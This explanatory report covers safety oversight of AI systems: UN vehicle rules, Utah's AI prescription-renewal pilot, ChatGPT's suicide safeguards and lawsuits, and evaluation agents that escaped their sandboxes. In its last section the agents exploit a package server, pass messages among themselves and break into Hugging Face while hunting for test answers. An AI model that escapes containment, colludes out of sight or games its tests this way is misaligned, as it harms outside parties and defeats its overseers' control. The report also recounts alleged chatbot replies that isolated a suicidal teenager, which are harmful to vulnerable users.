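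A fixed test would have problems too. A manufacturer can design a product to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Fixed tests also miss faults that nobody expected. Waymo's recalled software stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove on, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault. Siddartha Khastgir, whose group at Warwick did some of the research behind the rules, calls the safety case and continuous learning from deployment a departure from traditional vehicle regulation (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)).

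But a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's argument has to be able to challenge it. The FAA accepted Boeing's assessment of MCAS without fully understanding it, and an authority that approves one or two automated cars a year may know even less than the FAA did. Under type approval, a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, so it has a reason to avoid the strictest one.

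Gaps in the UN rules make this worse. In September 2026 Britain told the forum's drafting group that some of the regulation's requirements had no matching instructions for assessing them, GlobalAutoRegs reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026), the forum won't vote on the guidance until March 2027. The regulation may already apply by then. The drafters also left remote assistance for a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. That is a long time to wait, given the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

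Most of these problems have practical remedies. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) asks whether competent, independent auditors have passed the safety case. Authorities could also agree on one reference driver with a published reaction time and braking rate. They could then require every manufacturer to report results against that driver as well as against any model of its own.

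An authority could also set some of the tests itself. It might collect recordings of several hundred encounters, including ones with school buses, roadworks and fog, and keep them secret from manufacturers. That is far too few to prove that a car is safe, but enough to show when a safety case greatly overstates what the system can do. The authority would have to replace the recordings regularly, because a manufacturer that learned which ones its system had failed could train the next version on them.

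## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Under the UN rules, a carmaker has to argue that its system is safe before the public uses it. For AI in medicine, Utah instead has a company start with a doctor checking every decision, and the state loosens the checks as evidence accumulates. In January 2026 the state announced that a chatbot made by Doctronic, a New York company, would renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. No other state had approved an AI system to take part legally in such decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

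Seven months into the trial, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that the system worked without human oversight, but that was only planned for later.

### From the identity check to the pharmacy

The procedure is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

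1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
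5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label saying that it came from an AI system. A pharmacist with doubts can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point and has to see a clinician, in person or remotely, after a limited number of renewals. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

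The signed list has 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and nasal sprays to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It leaves out injectable drugs and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them). The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

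Leaving a drug off the list eliminates the hazard even if the chatbot asks the wrong questions. Escalation is weaker because it depends on the system detecting cases it can't handle, and a patient who doesn't know her kidneys are failing can't tell the chatbot. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation, but that model may miss the same problems as the chatbot.

### Setting the law aside

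Utah normally forbids prescribing without a licence. Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing won't enforce that rule, or parts of the telehealth law, against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreed procedure. This arrangement is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator suspends particular rules for one company, for a limited time and on stated conditions, partly to learn whether the rules need changing.

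Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its system accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Utah can withdraw the legal protection that Doctronic depends on, whereas Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stop.

One weakness of the trial is that the AI office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. Its launch announcement said the project "aims to demonstrate" that safe, well-regulated AI can improve patients' use of their medicines, whereas a neutral tester would aim to find out whether it can. Independent evaluation would help, but the original plan included none. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, pointed this out in a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous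 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent review.

### Two hundred and fifty of what?

The agreement sets out three stages of review by doctors.

| Cases | Review | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | Stop a bad renewal |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | Correct a bad renewal once the patient may already have the drug |
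| Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Mostly measure how often errors occur |

Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. The signed agreement originally set the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. According to the state's FAQ, the threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total, and an amendment changed it to the current 250 in each medication group. Moving to the next stage also requires the office's approval.

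The amendment is an improvement. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, and 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets can no longer end that review for blood thinners. A group's average can still mislead, though, because the class with the blood thinners also includes aspirin. If most of its 250 renewals were for aspirin, they would provide little evidence about renewals of apixaban, a much more hazardous drug.

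The plan for the second stage is less clear. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review them all. Sampling would cut the number of reviewed patients from 1,000 to about 100.

### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's percentages work out as follows for every 100 requests.

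| System's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72) | about 65 (91%) | about 7 (9%), where the doctor wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor (28) | about 19 (69%) | about 9 (31%), where the doctor found the system too cautious |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, which affects how precise the 91 percent agreement figure is. The 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 84 to 95 percent if the system had recommended 100 renewals, and about 89 to 93 percent if it had recommended 1,000.

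When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise this figure, because the second doctor didn't see the renewals the first had approved and might have objected to some of them.

The reviewers also worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor may not have known about it either, so both could make the same mistake. Doctors are also prone to automation bias when they see a recommendation before deciding. Agreement between the doctors and the AI is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

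After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a doctor approved every renewal, so they reflect the combined performance of the doctor and the AI.

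Doctronic had told Utah that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. At that rate, doctors would have disagreed with about 1 renewal in 125, but they disagreed with about 1 in 11. The study behind the 99.2 percent figure was never good evidence about renewals, because urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription. Its measure of agreement may also have been loose, because the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of the same cases. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors.

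The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. For newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the FAQ requires at least 95 percent agreement and no missed *hard stops*, the rules that force the system to refuse or hand over a case. Doctronic's agreement rate is 91 percent by one count and 97 percent by another, so a 95 percent minimum means little unless the state also specifies how to count agreement.

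Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some escalations too cautious. This would spare patients unnecessary delays, but it might also let through cases that the cautious version would have caught. Doctors would need to review the new version from the start.

The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the office must make a new decision to continue. The published results all come from the stage in which a doctor approves each renewal, so they don't show how the system performs on its own.

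### What 250 clean cases would show

By the rule of three, if 250 renewals produce no serious errors, the serious error rate is probably below 1.2 percent. With 1,250 renewals, it is probably below 0.24 percent. If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a year, those rates would mean 1,200 and 240 serious errors a year, respectively. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials are too small to show it.

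Whether that is good enough depends on the drug. Mistakenly renewing vitamin E will rarely hurt anyone, but mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, and wrongly refusing to renew it can lead to a stroke. Limits of 1.2 percent and 0.24 percent are both much too loose for such drugs.

The evidence is even weaker if we count only the requests the system should catch. Suppose 1 patient in 50 has a condition that makes renewal dangerous. The first 250 patients would include about five of them, and the first 1,250 about 25. A system that caught all five might still miss up to 45 percent of later ones, and one that caught all 25 might miss up to 11 percent.

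Doctronic could improve on this faster by testing with fictional patients than by waiting for more real ones. It could write scripts for several thousand patients, each with a hidden danger such as a new drug interaction, and have testers play them. If the system caught the danger in all of 3,000 varied cases, it would probably miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangers of that kind. The doctors' reviews would then show whether real patients raised problems that the scripts had left out.

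Sampling in the final stage offers little protection. If doctors review a random 10 percent of renewals, an average of ten bad renewals will go out by the time they see one, however rare the error is. At 5 percent, the average is twenty. For a drug whose errors can kill, doctors should review every renewal for much longer before moving to sampling.

Utah's newer pilots take more account of risk. August AI, which also renews prescriptions, plans to start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will review its first 100 patients in advance and the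 next 400 afterwards. At best, those reviews could show that error rates are below about 3 percent and 0.6 percent, but that is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner. The newer rules also require a return to full review by doctors after a critical failure or a severe adverse event.

### Pharmacy records and medical records

Critics of the pilot object that Doctronic can renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but a full record might also contain a blood test showing kidney damage, which matters for patients taking the diabetes drug metformin, or a hospital letter telling the patient to stop taking a drug.

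The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out three options the state considered in May. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or give the patient a free remote appointment. It could have Doctronic recommend these steps and note the reason if the patient declined, or it could change nothing. The office preferred a recommendation to a requirement.

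The office argued that a strict rule would add little safety, because the drug list already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most. It also noted that many renewals are already based on limited information. Clinics often approve them in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The office expected the pilot to produce useful data, including on why patients decline to share their records. It also worried that a strict rule might shut out the people with most to gain, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

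Even the strict option would let a patient without records have a free appointment instead, which weakens the access argument. The comparison with existing practice also has limits, as the memo acknowledges. A local pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and past test results matter most in long-term illness.

The memo also contradicts itself. It plays down the need for records because the drug list supposedly excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes that Doctronic have laboratory results on file for four drugs on the list: three that prevent blood clots, and chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. In effect, records would be strictly required for the riskier drugs and voluntary for the rest, which is more sensible than applying any of the three options to all 190.

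### What doctors object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials declined the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), partly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

The board argued in a letter, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, that each refill calls for a fresh assessment, and that patients who don't get one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Mello added that an expiring prescription gives doctors a way to bring patients in and catch other problems. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician judges whether the drug caused it. The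 American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to seek strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

Supporters reply that many patients don't get that sort of attention. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who run out of refills may stop taking their medicine. Researchers associate missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them much.

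Critics tend to compare the chatbot to an attentive doctor, while supporters compare it to a hurried doctor or none at all. Either comparison may be right for a particular patient. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, and the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group that could supply such evidence. Utah could offer the service to a randomly chosen half of the eligible patients who want it, then compare how often patients in each half ran out of medicine or went to hospital.

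The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and that a physician chosen by the board, rather than by the company or the AI office, will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Who is liable for a bad renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. The FAQ now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or carry malpractice coverage that includes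 AI.

Each renewal also carries a licensed physician's name. The FAQ says this guarantees that a practitioner is accountable for every order, and that the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the licensing division won't enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI, doesn't deal directly with the patient and serves only as the named prescriber. The FAQ's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention this clause.

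The exemption has some justification, since it would be unfair to discipline a doctor for a decision she never saw. But her name on the prescription doesn't mean she checked it. She may still be sued, which would make her a convenient person to blame. It would be more honest to name the company as the prescriber and use the doctor's name only for renewals she has reviewed.

### Where the FDA stands

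In the United States, states license doctors, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, and therefore the state's to regulate. Some experts told the Associated Press that the AI falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical decisions. The executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission.

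Utah can't settle the question because its waiver covers only state law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits it needs. In January the FDA said the programme fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July the agency had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thinks the agency may defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or later require authorisation.

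If the FDA does not review the software, each state's review will be the only government check before patients there use it. Doctronic has discussed its system with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. A state that copied Utah's waiver without its medication groups or its independent review could let the same software renew prescriptions on its own based on much weaker evidence.

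## Consumer chatbots and people in crisis

Doctronic's chatbot in Utah works from a list of permitted drugs, and a doctor has so far reviewed every renewal. ChatGPT has no list of permitted uses and no professional checking its answers, yet some people turn to it when they are thinking of suicide, a use nobody specified. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that people brought ChatGPT deeply personal decisions and that some of them were in serious distress. The company can't easily exclude crises from ChatGPT's operational design domain, because someone may start with homework and mention suicide weeks later, and a bare refusal at that point could also do harm.

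### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that the company was negligent in both respects. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents allege that the chatbot isolated their son by presenting itself as the only confidant who understood him, and that it discussed suicide methods with him.

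The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent (Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In a separate statement, OpenAI said the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

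Both sides' numbers could be right, though. In that case, the software repeatedly detected the danger and recommended help, and the conversation carried on. A more accurate classifier would have made little difference, since even the strictest threshold produced 23 alarms. The complaint describes a system in which an alarm triggered nothing that could interrupt the conversation or bring in another person.

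No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT was responsible. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. In the latest reported step, in August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The cases concern GPT-4o, an older model, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which is on the plaintiffs' side. OpenAI removed that model from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to City News Service's report on another suit, *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

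### The safeguards, one after another

OpenAI has added several layers since the Raines sued, so the current list is longer than the one Adam encountered.

1. Training comes first. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with sympathy.
2. Classifiers, which are separate learned models, look for replies that break the rules and block them. The settings are stricter for minors and for people who aren't logged in. OpenAI admitted that some replies had got through because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.
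3. The chatbot refers people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The model does this because of its training, so a model that drifts away from its training may also stop referring people.
4. Since September 2025, OpenAI has routed some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before replying. The company says such models follow its safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).
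5. Age prediction, which began in January 2026, guesses whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system applies the teenage protections when it is unsure.
6. Parental controls let a parent set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. They work only if the parent has linked an account to the teenager's, and they don't let parents read the conversations.
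7. Human review is the last layer. In 2025 OpenAI's reviewers looked at conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended human review with an optional feature for adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user names a friend or relative, who has to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify this person. A trained reviewer then looks at the case, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send the contact a short message that asks them to check in and includes nothing from the chat.

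This comes closest to addressing the gap the Raine complaint describes, because an alert can now reach someone outside the conversation. But an adult has to set it up beforehand, and isolated people may have nobody to name as a contact.

Routing, parental alerts and the trusted contact all depend on software recognising distress in what the user writes. If it misses the distress, they all fail together, much as the clinic's pharmacist never sees a conversation that both filters let through. In a recent suit, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that in March 2026, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that it never alerted them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). No court has tested these allegations either.

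### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" offers an answer that breaks its rules.

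Part of the explanation is that small risks add up over many messages. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to 1 in 1,000 messages from people in crisis, independently each time. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is 2 percent over 20 messages and 63 percent over 1,000. A developer could test 3,000 single messages without a failure, which by the rule of three would show a rate below about 1 in 1,000, and the model could still give a dangerous reply to most people in crisis who talk to it for months.

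The replies also aren't independent, because a language model bases each one on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has agreed that nobody else understands the user, its next reply is more likely to reinforce that belief. A months-long conversation may also look very different from the examples used in safety training, and learned models are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

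The meaning of a message can also depend on earlier ones. An ordinary question about a medicine may be alarming if the person said an hour earlier that they wanted to die. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't detect this, and neither can a model that has no information from earlier chats if the person said it in one of those. OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in later chats for a limited time.

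OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that its changes improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the signs were spread over several chats. It doesn't give the rates before or after the changes. If "50 percent" means a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share was at most two-thirds before the changes. Yet seven months earlier the company had reported over 95 percent reliability in challenging long conversations. The newer test must have been much harder or measured something else, so a high score on one set of long conversations is weak evidence of how a chatbot will perform on another.

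### How many people, and how often the model responds well

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis. The third column multiplies each rate by the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The last two columns give the share of replies from an earlier and a newer version of GPT-5 that met OpenAI's standard in its own automated tests.

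| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week (arithmetic) | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Unhealthy attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. If the rates have stayed the same, each additional 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

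Each test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 9 percent failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million people. For real conversations, OpenAI estimates that inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent, but it hasn't published the rate before or after. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of the 1.2 million people still received inadequate replies, that would be 12,000 people a week.

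The automated scores measure agreement with OpenAI's written description of a good reply, so they can't reveal a mistake in that description. The company also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies, and they found 52 percent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o. But the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a clinician could still object to replies that scored perfectly against one written standard.

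Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, gave a less favourable assessment of the teenage version of ChatGPT in October 2026, rating it an "unacceptable risk". On more than 200 prompts that the testers thought warranted a crisis response, ChatGPT offered no resource a quarter of the time, not even a general suggestion of medical help. The figure comes from Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). As the plaintiff, Oregon has reason to pick the worst number available.

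With 200 independent prompts, the margin of error puts the true failure rate between about 19 and 31 percent. OpenAI's 91 percent came from different prompts, so this result doesn't contradict it. But giving a phone number is about the least a safeguard can do, and the version tested had the strongest protections.

### A fixed trigger or a learned classifier

A developer could use a *fixed trigger*, a rule that hands the user to a trained person whenever a message contains certain phrases. The rule works the same on the thousandth message as on the first, and the user can't persuade the chatbot to ignore it. But people in crisis often hint, misspell words or write in another language, so a list of phrases will miss many of them. It will also flag song lyrics, news stories and essays on *Hamlet* that contain the same phrases.

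A learned classifier can detect hints of a crisis, and its developer can set the threshold for flagging them. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms. Because crises are rare among all users, even a small false-alarm rate produces a very large number of false alarms. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease.

The next table applies invented error rates to 800 million weekly users, of whom 1.2 million are in crisis.

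| Detector | Real cases caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases (catches 40%, false alarm for 0.1% of other users) | 480,000 | 720,000 | 800,000 | 38% |
| Classifier, high threshold (60%, 0.05%) | 720,000 | 480,000 | 400,000 | 64% |
| Classifier, low threshold (90%, 1%) | 1.08 million | 120,000 | 8 million | 12% |

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms from the low threshold would take about 43,000 full-time staff, and reviewing those from the fixed phrases would take about 6,000. OpenAI describes its review team for trusted contacts as small, so it can't be reviewing nearly as many alarms as either method would raise.

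A missed crisis can end in death. A false alarm usually does much less harm, but how much depends on the response it triggers. Seeing a crisis line's number under an essay on *Hamlet* is a minor annoyance. An alert to a parent may put a teenager in danger if the parent is the source of the distress. A mistaken police visit can be frightening or worse, and people who have been through one may stop telling anyone how they feel.

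A single threshold for every response therefore makes little sense. The software could show a crisis line and withhold dangerous details at the slightest sign of risk, send the conversation to a human reviewer when the signs are stronger or keep recurring, and contact someone else only after the reviewer agrees. Counting alarms over time would also help. If the complaint's figures are right, a rule requiring human review after three messages flagged with more than 90 percent confidence would have applied in the Raine case, but it would not apply to a single line of Shakespeare.

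A fixed trigger is a useful backstop for the most explicit statements, where missing one would be hardest to excuse. To actually hand the user over, it would have to connect them to a counsellor rather than just give them a phone number, and the counselling service would need enough staff for the extra demand.

### Companion-chatbot laws and the objections

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. As signed, it requires an operator to:

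- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish it;
- make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made.

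People injured because an operator broke the law can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service.

Both laws require companies to have a safeguard but don't specify how well it must work. A chatbot that missed half of all crises could comply, and the number of referrals wouldn't reveal this, because it includes only the crises the system caught and its false alarms. California could learn much more by requiring an outside tester to run scripted conversations, some hundreds of messages long, and publish how many crises the system missed. The exemption for bots used only for customer service is another weakness, because it may well cover the clinic's medicine assistant, and a patient who has taken an overdose might write to it first.

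States are also using older laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one investigation than to eight. Oregon sued in November, seeking at least $2 billion under its trade-practices law and other claims. It alleges that until August 2026 a child over 13 could open an account without OpenAI confirming a parent's permission.

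The main objection to stronger safeguards is privacy. To find people in crisis, software has to scan everyone's conversations, and a safety summary keeps a note about one of the most sensitive things a person can say. Age checks add to the objection because an adult mistaken for a teenager has to give Persona, an outside company, a selfie or an identity document to regain full access. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes these within seven days and doesn't pass them on. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have complained about being misjudged. OpenAI called age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

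The other common worry is that chatbots will block too much. A chatbot that ends every conversation about despair may push people towards one with no safeguards, and someone who isn't in danger may just want to talk about a bad week. OpenAI has some evidence that caution needn't spoil ordinary use. Its testers showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries. But the test used everyday chats, so it doesn't show how the summaries affect people who are grieving or depressed but not suicidal, who are the most likely to set off a false alarm.

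## AI agents that reached systems they were not authorised to enter

AI agents, unlike chatbots, act directly on live computers, so developers test powerful agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. This approach, called containment, does not require trusting the agent, provided the sandbox holds whatever the agent tries. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

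### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

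The main barrier was that the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents sometimes need to install software, so they could use an internal server that held software packages and could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents got out by exploiting flaws in this server that nobody knew about. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents used this channel between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

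The agents were looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages were among those 198. Most agents already had a correct answer. Some kept going because they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

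From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face about them on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and told the public on 21 July.

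OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or software noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was |
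| 27 June | Suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and agents had administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

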